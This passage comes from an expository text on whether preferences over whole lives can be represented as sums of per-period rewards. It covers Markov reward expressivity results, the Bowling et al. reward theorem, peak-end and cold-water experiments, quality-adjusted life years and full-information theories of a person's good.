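Stationarity also rules out the way she discounted on the night of the orchestra's offer, because putting the same ordinary day before both options would have reversed her choice. She gave everything after the day of the offer half its weight, so the quarrel with her parents outweighed the advantage of signing by 1 to 0.8, and she declined. If her parents had been away until the next day, the quarrel would also have had half weight. Signing would then have been worth 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and she would have signed.

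### Two decades of law or music

The graduate could instead have a preference that no sum can represent, even if the values vary with age. Suppose she has two decades of work ahead and values continuity. A decade of music is worth 5 to her and a decade of law 4, but changing careers subtracts 3, because she loses her colleagues and has to start again at the bottom.

| First decade | Second decade | Calculation | Utility |
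|---|---|---|---|
| Music | Music | 5 + 5 | 10 |
| Law | Law | 4 + 4 | 8 |
| Law | Music | 4 + 5 − 3 | 6 |
| Music | Law | 5 + 4 − 3 | 6 |

She prefers music in both decades to law followed by music. If an additive utility represented this, we would have

$$u_1(\text{music}) + u_2(\text{music}) > u_1(\text{law}) + u_2(\text{music})$$

The second-decade terms cancel, so u₁(music) > u₁(law). But she also prefers law in both decades to music followed by law, so

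$$u_1(\text{law}) + u_2(\text{law}) > u_1(\text{music}) + u_2(\text{law})$$

This requires u₁(law) > u₁(music), which contradicts the first result. Letting the values depend on the decade doesn't remove the contradiction, since both inequalities are about the first decade. Discounting the second decade doesn't either, because its terms cancel.

Her ranking is complete and transitive, and her utilities give consistent answers about gambles. But how much a first decade of music is worth to her depends on what follows it. A machine that tried to learn a separate value for each decade from equal numbers of her two answers could do no better than give each option a 50% chance in both questions, even though she would answer each question the same way every time.

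### Putting the past into the present

The usual repair is to let the state include the previous career. A second decade of music is then one thing after music and another after law, and the two can have different rewards:

| Decade | Reward |
|---|---|
| First decade, music | 5 |
| First decade, law | 4 |
| Music after music | 5 |
| Law after law | 4 |
| Music after law | 2 |
| Law after music | 1 |

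Law followed by music now has a return of 4 + 2 = 6, music followed by law has 5 + 1 = 6, and the two continuous careers still have 10 and 8. Each reward depends only on the present state and action, but the state now contains some history.

Qin and Rommeswinkel worked out when remembering one period is enough. Under continuity assumptions like Debreu's, a ranking is a sum of terms that each depend on two neighbouring periods if, once any period between the first and last is fixed, what comes before it is independent of what comes after. (Their notion of independence includes the extra condition on trade-offs.) Suppose the graduate has three decades, spends the second in law, and would like to return to music in the third only if she had played in the first. Independence fails because the first decade affects what she wants from the third even when the second is fixed, so the state would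 need to record whether she has ever been a musician.

We can always make the repair work by remembering everything. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, define the reward for a step as the amount by which it raises the utility of the life so far:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

Here h is the history before the step t, and h · t is that history with t added. If a decade of law has a utility of 4, and a decade of law followed by a decade of music has a utility of 6, the reward for the decade of music is 2. When we add up the rewards, each intermediate utility is added once and subtracted once, so only the utility of the whole life remains. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same subtraction to split a score for a language model's complete answer into contributions from each successive piece. Each contribution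 may depend on everything written up to that point.

We can write any ranking that has a utility function as a sum of rewards if the state includes the whole past. Calling a ranking additive is therefore informative only if we specify what the state leaves out.

The drawback is how much there is to learn. Suppose there are ten kinds of year:

| What a year's value may depend on | Values for a 5-year life | Values for a 40-year life |
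|---|---|---|
| The kind of year | 10 | 10 |
| The kind of year and the person's age | 50 | 400 |
| The kind of year and the kind before it | 110 | 110 |
| Nothing ruled out: one value per life | 100,000 | 10⁴⁰ |

The 110 values are ten for the first year and a hundred for the possible pairs afterwards. A discount factor would add one more number to the first and third rows. Ranking 100,000 lives by asking which of two is better takes about 1.5 million answers, even if the person never makes a mistake. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) cites this growth as a reason to doubt that rewards based on the full history are a sensible target for learning.

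Additivity also lets a machine generalise. If a year in the orchestra has the same value in every life, learning that value once improves the machine's predictions about thousands of lives that nobody has asked about. When the ranking is unrestricted, the machine can infer nothing about a third life from a preference between two others unless it makes a further assumption.

A *reward machine* is a compromise that uses a small, fixed number of internal states to record only the parts of the past that matter to the task. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026), an agent in a simulated office receives rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for reaching sub-tasks in the right order. The machine has to record which sub-task comes next, but not the route the agent took. For the two-decade graduate, it would only have to record one career.

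Another option is to add up the rewards and then apply a curve to the total. If the graduate gets 1 for each decade of music and 0 for each decade of law, a curve that converts totals of 0, 1 and 2 into utilities of 8, 6 and 10 reproduces her ranking exactly. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that both reward machines and curves of this kind can produce some orderings of policies that ordinary rewards cannot. But an agent using the curve still needs to remember its running total, because the first decade of music lowers her utility and the second raises it.

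### What a reward on the present state can express

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that maximising the expected sum of a reward captures everything we mean by a goal. To test it, researchers usually consider only *Markov* rewards, which depend on the present state and action but not on the earlier history. The restriction matters because rewards that can depend on the whole history can represent any utility function.

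Abel and colleagues imagine a designer who uses a reward to convey a task to a learning agent. The task may be a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories of a fixed length. They proved that, for each kind, some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express. The graduate's ranking is an ordering of trajectories that no Markov reward can express if the state records only the decade and not the previous career.

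One example has two states and two actions, and Alice accepts only the two policies that take different actions in the two states. If both are optimal, each action is optimal in each state, so always taking the first action must also be optimal, but Alice doesn't accept that policy. In another example, similar to the graduate's wish for continuity, a robot on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the state is only the robot's position, no Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all others.

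The proofs assume a finite environment, deterministic policies and a discount factor fixed in advance, but some tasks remain impossible even if Alice can choose the discount factor. Abel and colleagues also give a method for checking whether a suitable reward exists. Each preference becomes an inequality in the unknown rewards, as in the graduate's example, and a standard algorithm called linear programming either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that none exist. The algorithm runs in a reasonable time relative to the size of the problem, but somebody must first supply the preferences, which could mean ordering 100,000 lives.

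To see how common impossible tasks are, they drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets for each data point. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, so the counterexamples are not isolated cases. Suitable rewards became rarer as the acceptable policies differed more from each other. But random sets of policies don't much resemble what a person would want, so the experiment doesn't show how often human preferences would cause the same problem.

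Bowling and colleagues object to another of the counterexamples, in which Alice accepts one policy but rejects another that differs only in a state neither policy ever reaches. The two policies produce identical trajectories, and Russell's films of them would be identical too, so a preference between them is not a preference about what happens. The example shows that rewards cannot express every preference about policies, but it isn't evidence against using them to express preferences over lives.

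### A theorem about Markov rewards

Bowling and colleagues also give an exact condition for when a Markov reward exists. They start with preferences among gambles over finite histories and assume von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. The preferences must be complete and transitive, and mixing the same third outcome into two gambles must not change which is better. Finally, for any three outcomes there must be a gamble between the best and the worst that is exactly as good as the middle one. (The mixing axiom is also called independence, but it concerns alternatives of which only one will happen, whereas preferential independence concerns periods that all happen.)

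These axioms guarantee a utility function for whole histories. To get rewards for single steps, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom called *temporal γ-indifference*. Let A and B be two histories, and let t · A be the step t followed by A. For every step there must be a number γ between 0 and 1, which may depend on the step, such that

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma}(t \cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma}{1+\gamma} B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma}(t \cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma}{1+\gamma} A$$

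The fractions are probabilities and ∼ means "exactly as good as". For the simplest case, suppose γ is 1, t is a year of compulsory service, A is the orchestra and B is law. One coin toss gives her either service followed by the orchestra, or law straight away. Another gives her either service followed by law, or the orchestra straight away. The axiom requires her to be indifferent between the two tosses, so it cannot matter to her which career the service delays. When γ is less than 1, putting the service year first multiplies the difference in value between the careers by γ.

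The theorem states that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) for each step such that

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\, u(h)$$

The proof from the axioms to the formula is short. The first four axioms provide a utility function u, and we can set the utility of the empty history to zero. Define r(t) as the utility of the step t on its own. Now apply the fifth axiom with A as any history h and B as the empty history. Since the two gambles are equally good, their expected utilities are equal:

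$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma}\, u(t \cdot h) + 0 = \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma}\, r(t) + \tfrac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}\, u(h)$$

Multiplying by 1 + γ gives the formula. Applying it again to h, and then to what is left of h, turns the utility of the whole history into a sum of rewards, each discounted by the steps before it. Conversely, if the formula holds, u(t · h) − γ(t)u(h) equals r(t) for every history h. Setting the expressions for two histories equal and rearranging gives the fifth axiom.

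The graduate's preferences violate the fifth axiom. Take two lives that both begin with music. Under the formula, the difference in value between continuing with music and switching to law is γ(music) times the difference between music and law on their own. She prefers to continue, and the discount γ can't be negative, so music on its own must be better than law. But when both lives begin with law, she prefers to continue with law, so by the same reasoning law on its own must be better than music. The formula therefore can't represent her preferences.

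Because the discount may depend on the step, the formula can fit some preferences that a plain sum can't. Suppose we knew only that she prefers music–music to law–music and law–law to music–law. Rewards of −1 for music and −5 for law, with a discount of 1 after music and 0 after law, give these four lives values of −2, −5, −5 and −6, in that order, which matches both preferences. But this fit is strange because nothing that happens to her after a decade of law counts. It also implies that she is indifferent between law–law and law–music, which she isn't.

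Such discounts also have more sensible uses. After a year in a dangerous job, a person may have fewer years left to enjoy, so later rewards should perhaps count for less than they would after a year at a desk. Bowling and colleagues credit Pitis's *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) with arguing that a fixed discount cannot capture every preference we might consider rational, and that the discount should depend on the state and action.

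A person may also discount different parts of her life at different rates. Suppose the graduate can have music worth 3 or comfort worth 4 in a given year, and discounts music by a factor of 0.9 a year but comfort by 0.5. She chooses comfort for this year, by 4 to 3, but music for next year, by 2.7 to 2. To follow her present ranking, a machine has to keep track of how many years have passed, even though the value of each part of her life is an ordinary discounted sum.

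Later work still uses the theorem as a reference point. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) presents it as fully connecting rewards to preferences, given Bowling and colleagues' assumptions about how preferences between policies depend on preferences between outcomes.

### What a longer memory cannot repair

Adding history to the state helps when one period changes the value of another, but not when the person has no utility function for whole lives. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) infers from Bowling and colleagues' theorem that rewards cannot encode goals with incomparable or incommensurable values. Recording more of the graduate's past therefore won't settle a choice that both films left open.

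Strict limits cause a different problem. Suppose she wants as much music as possible, provided that her expected savings are not negative, and consider three lives:

| Life | Music | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Soloist | 10 | −4 |
| Teacher | 2 | 4 |
| Banker | 0 | 10 |

She prefers teaching to being a soloist, because the soloist ends up in debt. Suppose she instead chooses between two coin tosses, one between teaching and banking and the other between being a soloist and banking. The toss with teaching averages 1 for music and 7 for savings. The toss with the soloist averages 5 for music and 3 for savings, so it satisfies the limit and offers more music, and she prefers it. Mixing in the same third life has reversed her preference, which violates the axiom about gambles. No utility function for whole lives can represent these preferences, so no reward can either, however much of her past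 the state contains. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that tasks with constraints can fall outside their theorem.

Designers can instead use several reward numbers at each step, such as one for music and one for savings. Miura's *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that every set of deterministic policies has some reward of this kind that characterises it, including Alice's pair that take different actions in the two states. But a set of acceptable policies doesn't rank its members. To choose between two acceptable lives, the graduate would still need a general preference among policies or trajectories, which Miura leaves to future work.

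## Experiments in which people ranked whole episodes and whole lives

Psychologists and health economists have tested whether people's judgments of a whole episode or life match the sum of their judgments of its parts. In some studies, people judged something they had just been through, such as a minute of cold water or a colonoscopy. In others, they judged lives, weekends or illnesses they had only read about. Russell's viewer is more like the people in the second group of studies, because she has led neither of the lives she compares, but the most famous experiments are about pain that people had felt.

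### A minute of cold water

Kahneman and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain is Preferred to Less*, had 32 male students put a hand in painfully cold water twice. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14 °C for 60 seconds. The long trial began the same way but went on for another 30 seconds, while the experimenter gradually warmed the water to 15 °C, which was still painful but less so for most students. The students then chose which trial to repeat, and 22 of the 32 chose the long one.

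Suppose every ten seconds in the water causes 8 units of pain during the first minute and 6 units after that. The short trial then adds up to 48 units and the long one to 48 + 18 = 66. Giving different moments different weights can't make the long trial better, because the extra time only adds pain. Adding moments of misery should make an experience worse. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) call this requirement *temporal monotonicity* and think it has "the force of a logical principle".

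The students' choices fit the *peak-end rule*, which holds that people judge a past episode by its most intense moment and its last one. With the invented numbers, the average of the worst and last moments is 8 for the short trial and 7 for the long one. The rule ignores the episode's length, a pattern psychologists call *duration neglect*. A plain average of all the moments would also favour the long trial, at 7.3 against 8, so we can't tell from this experiment whether endings matter more than other moments.

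Kahneman and colleagues call choosing the long trial "a mistake". None of the students mentioned in their comments an advantage of the long trial that would justify the extra pain. Most could say which trial had lasted longer but didn't use that information when choosing. The researchers also doubted that anyone who had just spent 60 seconds in the water would turn down a dry towel to stay in while it slowly warmed up.

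They didn't offer anyone the towel. If they are right, though, the student's ranking of the two episodes conflicts with the choice he would make at the end of the first minute, and that choice seems wiser. The law graduate, by contrast, had ranked whole lives soundly but chose badly on the evening she turned down the orchestra.

### Colonoscopies

In a 1996 study of patients undergoing colonoscopy or a treatment for kidney stones, Redelmeier and Kahneman recorded patients' pain during the procedure and later asked them how much pain they had felt in total. Their answers correlated with the pain at the worst moment and during the last three minutes. The procedures varied greatly in length, but patients did not remember the long ones as particularly bad.

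This was only a correlation, so Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, ran a randomised trial with 682 outpatients. For about half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in the rectum for up to three minutes before taking it out. This was uncomfortable but hurt less than the earlier part of the procedure. Nobody told the patients which version they were getting. On a scale from 0 to 10, pain in the final three minutes averaged 1.7 for the patients with the added interval and 2.5 for the others. Afterwards, the patients with the added interval rated the total discomfort at 4.4, compared with 4.9 for the others, and 8.3% of them ranked the colonoscopy as the worst in a list of eight unpleasant experiences, compared with 14.0% of the others.

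The trial is weaker evidence than the cold-water experiment that people prefer more pain. The modified procedure lasted on average less than a minute longer, and its average pain was slightly lower, at 3.5 against 3.7. Multiplying average pain by duration gives about 97 for the modified procedure and 99 for the ordinary one, so the trial shows that patients remembered similar totals of pain differently. Average pain also predicted patients' ratings better than pain in the worst or the final minutes did. The correlation with ratings was 0.56 for average pain, 0.44 for the worst minutes, 0.33 for the final minutes and 0.10 for duration, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

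The researchers hoped that a better memory would bring patients back for their next colonoscopy. Over a median of 5.3 years, 53% of the patients with the added interval returned, compared with 48% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the comparison group happened to include more people with a previous colonoscopy, a follow-up appointment or an abnormal finding, all of which make people more likely to return. After adjusting for these differences, Redelmeier and colleagues estimated that the interval raised the odds of returning by 41%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 96%, so the effect may have been large or close to nothing.

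If the effect is real, it creates a problem for doctors that Kahneman and colleagues anticipated ten years earlier. Few patients would agree in advance to extra pain if its only benefit were a nicer memory. Yet most patients who had been through both versions would choose to repeat the longer one, and we usually think that someone who has tried both options knows best. The researchers left open which of these preferences a doctor should follow. A machine that learned from patients' retrospective choices would favour the longer procedure, even though nobody had decided that those choices should take priority.

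### How the findings have held up

*All's well that ends (and peaks) well* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) pooled 174 results from studies of the peak-end rule. The peak and end together correlated at 0.58 with people's overall judgments (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66), while the effect of duration was close to zero. These results are good evidence for both the rule and the neglect of duration.

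The average of all the moments predicted people's judgments about as well as the peak and end did. Someone who judges by the average uses every moment, and differs from someone who adds the moments up only by ignoring how many there were. The evidence is therefore stronger for duration neglect than for the peak-end rule. Stephanie Tully and Tom Meyvis argued in 2016 that people don't inherently give endings extra weight.

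The peak-end rule also seems to work less well for longer events, which is a problem for applying it to whole lives. Simon Kemp, Christopher Burt and Laura Furneaux (2008) asked students on holiday to report their happiness by text message and later asked how happy the holiday had been. The peak and end were not especially good predictors of the students' later answers, and happiness on the most memorable or unusual day was a better one. A holiday is still much shorter than a career or a life, so these findings may not extend to either.

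### Lives made worse by pleasant years

In *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, Diener, Wirtz and Oishi (2001) asked people to judge whole lives from short descriptions. One was about Jen, an invented woman who never married and had no children. In one version, she was extremely happy until she died instantly and painlessly in a car crash, at 30 for some participants and at 60 for others. In another, she lived five more years, which were pleasant but less so than the earlier ones. Participants rated how desirable her life was as a whole and how much total happiness it contained.

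The extra years lowered the ratings. Diener and colleagues call this the James Dean effect, after the actor who died at 24. They also found the reverse, which they call the Alexander Solzhenitsyn effect, after the Russian writer who survived the labour camps. Participants rated a terrible life as more desirable when it was extended by years that were bad, but less so. Kahneman describes the experiments in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) and reports that doubling Jen's life from 30 to 60 years made no difference to either rating, even though one of the questions was about total happiness.

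A sum can't produce these ratings, but an average can. Suppose Jen's good years are worth 9 each and the extra years 3:

| Jen's life | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 very happy years | 270 | 9.0 |
| 30 very happy years and 5 pleasant ones | 285 | 8.1 |
| 60 very happy years | 540 | 9.0 |
| 30 terrible years | −270 | −9.0 |
| 30 terrible years and 5 less terrible ones | −295 | −8.4 |

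Ranking the five lives by their average value per year gives the order that the participants' ratings suggest. This rule violates independence between periods, because five years worth 3 each would improve a life with an average of 2 but worsen one with an average of 9. Diener and colleagues attribute their results to the heavy weight people put on endings. However, the added years always came last and always changed the average, so these comparisons can't separate the two explanations. Moving the five milder years to the middle of Jen's life would help separate them.

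These participants had no memories of Jen's life to distort their judgments. They might have ignored duration because each saw only one life and had nothing to compare its length with. Kahneman also suspected this and urged the researchers to show both versions to the same person. He didn't believe that reasonable people would say five slightly happy years made a life substantially worse, and he writes that he was wrong. The students' parents and older friends gave similar answers.

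Still, what people rate as a desirable life for Jen may not be what they would want if they were Jen. Suppose she could choose at 30 between the car crash and another five pleasant years. Almost anyone would choose the five years, whether for themselves or on her behalf. A machine that treated the ratings as preferences over lives, and could act on them, would favour the crash. The most likely explanation is that when people are asked how desirable a life is, they grade it much as they would a restaurant, where a bad dessert lowers the mark. Russell's viewer has to say which life she would prefer to lead, which is a different question and one that the best-known study of whole lives didn't ask.

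People also rate lives higher or lower because of things the person never experienced. Rozin and Stellar (2009), in *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives*, had students rate 18 described lives and found that events after a person's death changed the ratings of both quality and happiness. One can reasonably think a scientist's life went better if her theory is vindicated after she dies, but it is hard to see how that could have made her happier. The students' judgment of how good a life was probably influenced their judgment of how it felt. If so, asking people about total happiness is not a reliable way to find out what they think the moments of a life were worth.

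### Dinners and a disagreeable aunt

*Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes* (Loewenstein and Prelec, 1993) collected evidence that people often want their worst years first and their best ones last. They should want the opposite if every year of delay makes a good thing less valuable. In one earlier study, most people preferred a job with rising wages to an otherwise identical job with falling ones, even though someone with falling wages could save the early money and end up with more.

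Loewenstein and Prelec asked Harvard students about two free dinners. Of the 82 who preferred a fancy French restaurant to a local Greek one, 80% wanted the French dinner in one month rather than in two. When they had to schedule both dinners, 57% put the Greek one first. At least 37% therefore wanted the French dinner sooner when it was the only dinner and later when it was part of a sequence.

Loewenstein and Prelec got the same pattern when they replaced the Greek dinner with dinner at home, so it wasn't caused by something peculiar about following Greek food with French. Most of these students would have eaten at home anyway, so the two questions offered practically the same futures and differed only in that one of them described both evenings. Russell's films would always show the other evenings too. People who watch whole sequences may therefore report different preferences from people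 who think about one event at a time, even if nobody has told them anything new.

The time between events also affects the order people prefer. Loewenstein and Prelec asked 48 visitors to a Chicago museum to schedule one weekend with friends and one with an irritating aunt. When the weekends were consecutive, 90% wanted to see the aunt first, but only 52% did when the weekends were six months apart. People apparently treat neighbouring weekends as one sequence that ought to improve, and distant weekends as separate events. It isn't clear whether they would treat two decades of a career as one sequence or as separate events.

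Their most direct test of additivity uses five Saturdays. The person eats at home on four of them and has a French dinner on either the first or the third. Of 51 museum visitors, 88% chose the third. They then made the same choice with a lobster dinner on the fifth Saturday in both plans. This time 51% chose to have the French dinner on the first Saturday, so at least 39% of the visitors must have changed their answer. Under an additive ranking, the lobster dinner couldn't have changed the choice, because both plans include it.

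Loewenstein and Prelec explain this by two motives, a wish for things to get better and a wish to spread good things out. In their model, the value of a sequence is

$$V = \sum_t u_t + \beta \sum_t d_t + \sigma \sum_t |d_t|$$

Here u is the value of each period, and d is how much less the person has had by the end of that period than she would have had if the total were spread evenly. A positive β means she likes improvement, and a negative σ means she dislikes unevenness. The table applies the model to a shorter version with three weekends, counting a dinner at home as 0, French as 1 and lobster as 2. The weights, β = 0.2 and σ = −0.5, are invented.

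| Plan | Total | Sum of d | Sum of sizes of d | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, home, home | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Home, French, home | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| French, home, lobster | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2.70 |
| Home, French, lobster | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.40 |

The French dinner is better in the middle if there is no lobster dinner, but better first if there is one, because delaying it would crowd both treats together at the end. The model needs only two numbers beyond the values of the dinners, so a person's ranking can be non-additive and still simple enough for a machine to learn.

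Andrade (2012) notes that many later studies confirmed the preference for improving sequences. It doesn't hold for everything. *Better is worse, worse is better* reports a small classroom survey in which students chose between receiving 300 yuan in 26 weeks and 200 in 52 weeks, or the same sums in the reverse order. An overwhelming majority wanted the larger sum first, which is sensible because money received early can be spent at any time after that. A machine that had learned from people's choices about dinners that they like to save the best for last would get this choice wrong.

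### Adding up years of health

To decide whether a treatment is worth its price, health economists need a single number for the whole course of a patient's health. The standard number is a sum of *quality-adjusted life years*, so additivity matters to them. Each year of life is multiplied by a weight for the patient's state of health, with 1 for full health and 0 for death. One common way to find the weight is the *time trade-off*, in which people say how many healthy years would be as good as a longer period in poor health.

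Suppose the graduate is indifferent between ten years with a painful shoulder and seven healthy years. A year with the painful shoulder then has a weight of 0.7. If she plays for four years in full health and then has six years of pain, her ten years total 4 × 1 + 6 × 0.7 = 8.2 quality-adjusted life years, ignoring discounting. If she has the six painful years first and then recovers, the total is the same.

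Abraham Mehrez and Amiram Gafni proposed an alternative in 1989, the *healthy-years equivalent*, which values the whole path at once. Their method uses two gambles. The graduate first considers the path on which the pain comes last, and says what chance of ten healthy years, with immediate death otherwise, would be exactly as good. Suppose she says 80%. She then says how many healthy years for certain would be as good as that gamble. If her answer is 7.5, the path is worth 7.5 healthy years. She might give the path on which she recovers a value of 9. (These answers are invented.)

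Anthony Culyer and Adam Wagstaff objected in 1993 that the gambles are unnecessary. If a person values the path and the guaranteed healthy years the same as one gamble, and her preferences are consistent, then she values them the same as each other and could have matched them directly. This is a good objection to the procedure, but it doesn't affect the main idea of asking about the whole path.

Several teams asked people to value both a whole sequence of events and its separate parts, then compared the answers. Jeff Richardson, Jane Hall and Glenn Salkeld (1996) used breast cancer scenarios with several phases and found that the values people gave the separate phases did not add up to the value they gave the whole. Miriam Kuppermann and colleagues (1997) studied prenatal testing, where a path may include the test, a wait, a result and what the woman does about it, and also found that scores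 for the separate events were a poor substitute for asking about the path. Paul Krabbe and Gouke Bonsel (1998) reported that the order of good and bad health could affect how people valued a sequence.

These mismatches are only limited evidence against additivity. The graduate's answers of 7.5 and 9 conflict with the plain sum of 8.2, but an additive ranking that gives later years more weight could produce them. The weight of 0.7 may also be wrong. She gave it for ten years of pain and might find six years proportionally easier, or she might take a gamble for reasons that have little to do with her shoulder. Comparing the two totals tests all of these assumptions at once, so a disagreement doesn't show which one failed.

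Jonathan Treadwell (1998) tested independence on its own. He asked people to choose between health paths that were identical for part of the time, then changed the identical part and checked whether they still made the same choice. This is the same logic as the lobster dinner, but here people's preferences satisfied independence in most of his tests, as the additive model predicts. Han Bleichrodt and Martin Filko (2008) also designed tests that avoid the confounding assumptions. Their results supported quality-adjusted life years for the group as a whole, but less strongly for individuals.

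A sum can describe a group better than it describes the group's members, because individual errors can cancel out in the average. Suppose one patient wants her good years first and values the path with late pain at 9.2 years, while another wants to end well and values it at 7.2. Their average is 8.2, as the sum predicts, but the sum is wrong by a year for each of them. A health ministry with one budget for everyone can accept those errors. The individual results are the relevant ones for Russell's person-by-person models, since an assistant that used the average would misadvise both patients. None of these studies settles what to do about patients whose preferences change after they fall ill.

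### Mistakes, or the shape of a life

When someone's ranking of whole episodes or lives doesn't match the sum of their parts, she may have made a mistake, or she may care about something the sum leaves out.

Kahneman explains the cold-water and colonoscopy results by distinguishing two selves. The *experiencing self* lives through each moment and could say at any time whether it hurts. The *remembering self* judges the episode afterward and makes the decisions. When the remembering self chooses the long trial, the experiencing self endures another 30 seconds of pain. On this account, we should be suspicious of retrospective judgments, because the self that makes them doesn't suffer the consequences. But in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman argues that a theory of well-being must consider both what people want and how their lives feel as they live them.

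Russell in effect answers that Harriet makes no mistake if she prefers one glorious year to five good ones. This correctly shows that such a preference is permissible, but it doesn't show that the students in the cold-water experiment had one. They could have accepted 30 extra seconds of pain to get a better memory, which would be an intelligible choice. Kahneman and colleagues considered and rejected this explanation, concluding that the students simply liked one memory better and trusted it.

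In "Well-Being and Time" (1991), the philosopher David Velleman argues that the value of a life depends on more than the sum of the well-being in its moments. He compares two lives. One begins with deprivation and a troubled youth, and leads through struggle to success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, and declines through a series of disasters to a miserable old age. Even if the two sums are equal, most people would say the first life is better.

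A preference for improvement could explain this, but Velleman thinks the order matters because of how the events are connected. Suppose a couple have ten bad years of marriage. In one continuation, they learn from their troubles and become happy together. In another, they divorce and each is equally happy with someone new. The moments may be just as good in both, but only the first continuation redeems the ten bad years, because the couple learned from them. Similarly, success earned through long effort can make the effort worthwhile in retrospect, which winning the lottery can't do. On this view, the value of a bad decade depends on what later comes of it.

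Some of this may come from readers failing to hold the sums equal. A miserable old man who remembers his triumphs probably feels worse than one who never had any, and someone who has escaped poverty may enjoy her comforts more. If readers imagine these feelings, the life that gets worse contains less well-being than the one that improves, and a sum can explain their verdict. Velleman's example of the two marriages is harder to explain this way, because the two happy endings can feel the same from day to day. Someone who thinks a life's value is the sum of its well-being would have to say that people are wrong to care which ending happens.

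The cold-water experiment is good evidence for Kahneman's reading and almost none for Velleman's. Nothing in the last 30 seconds redeems the first 60, and the students offered no such reason. The dinners don't support Velleman either. Loewenstein and Prelec suggest that people put the best dinner later partly because they enjoy looking forward to it. In that case, an evening at home with a French dinner to come is better than an ordinary evening at home, and a machine that measured each evening properly might find that the value of the whole sequence is the sum of its evenings. The health paths are some evidence about order but little about meaning, because a list of symptoms and durations contains hardly any story. The posthumous events support Velleman more, because they can change what a life amounted to without changing any of its moments.

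The judgments about Jen seem to mix preference with error. Five mildly pleasant years might spoil the shape of a brilliant life, but the same participants ignored whether she lived for 30 years or 60, and it is hard to think of a reasonable view on which that doesn't matter. A useful check is to point out the feature people seem to have ignored and ask again. A preference for the repaired marriage would probably survive this, but a preference for the longer cold-water immersion probably wouldn't survive an offer to stop early. By that standard, a machine should treat a departure from the sum as part of a person's preferences if it survives the check, and correct for it as noise if it doesn't.

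The films would not make this correction automatically, because by the end of one the viewer is looking back on a life, much as a patient looks back on a colonoscopy. Fredrickson and Kahneman came close to testing this. They showed people longer and shorter versions of pleasant and unpleasant film clips, and found that length had little effect on how people judged them, and even less when they judged from memory. A viewer comparing two whole lives would therefore need some help, such as a reminder that one life is twice as long as the other, but it is hard to remind her without steering her.

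### Choosing against one's own happiness

These comparisons all assume we know what the parts of a life are worth, which researchers usually measure by pain or happiness. Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz and colleagues (2012) tested whether people choose what they expect to make them happiest. They gave survey respondents pairs of imaginary options, such as a job that paid $80,000 and allowed seven and a half hours of sleep a night, and one that paid $140,000 and allowed six. Respondents said which option would make them happier and which they thought they would choose.

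The two answers agreed about 83% of the time, and the differences were systematic. Respondents' expectations about their sense of purpose, control over their lives, family's happiness and social status helped to explain what they would choose, even after the researchers controlled for predicted happiness. Many respondents seem to have wanted things other than their own happiness, as Russell's definition allows. They were not misremembering an experience or overlooking how long it lasted.

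These choices were hypothetical, but the same researchers later surveyed 561 American medical students who had just submitted their real rankings of hospital training programmes, which take several years to complete. The trade-offs implied by these rankings also differed substantially from those implied by the students' predictions of how happy each programme would make them.

If the law graduate prefers the orchestra even though she would be happier at the firm every year, her ranking won't match the sum of her happiness. But her ranking may still be additive, with a year of music worth more to her than a happier year of law.

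## The fully informed judge who compares lives from the inside

Suppose the law graduate prefers the orchestra even though the firm would make her happier. Some philosophers say the better life for her is the one she would want if she knew exactly what each life was like. This is a *full-information theory*, which uses the wishes of a fully informed judge to define what is *good* for a person. The judge is similar to the viewer of Russell's two films, but Russell uses the viewer's choice to define what a person *prefers*. Philosophers have found many problems with the full-information theory, and several of them also apply to Russell's films.

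### What she would want if she knew everything

Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian moral philosopher, considered defining a man's good as whatever he would now desire if he foresaw and adequately imagined all the consequences of everything he could do. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*, observes that people who quote this definition seldom notice that Sidgwick rejected it. He thought a fully informed person could still have irrational desires, so he added that the desires must be in harmony with reason.

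Parfit uses John Rawls's example of a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass to show why one might want this addition. Suppose the man could do great work in mathematics instead and, knowing all about both lives, still prefers counting grass. A full-information theory implies that counting grass is best for him. Russell can accept this case more easily, because he only has to say that the man prefers it.

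Richard Brandt's 1979 version describes a procedure for becoming informed, which he called *cognitive psychotherapy*. Velleman (1988) explains in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* that the person draws on the science of her day, publicly available evidence and logic, and pictures every relevant fact to herself vividly and repeatedly. Her rational desires are the ones she has after doing this. Suppose the graduate wants to be a lawyer only because her parents praised nothing but exam results. If the wish would fade once she had repeatedly pictured where it came from and what lawyers do all day, it isn't rational.

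Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, objects that limiting the judge's information to the science of a person's day makes that person's good depend implausibly on when she lives. For example, if a viola player sat in front of the trumpets before anyone knew that loud sound damages hearing, her seat would count as good for her even though it made her deaf.

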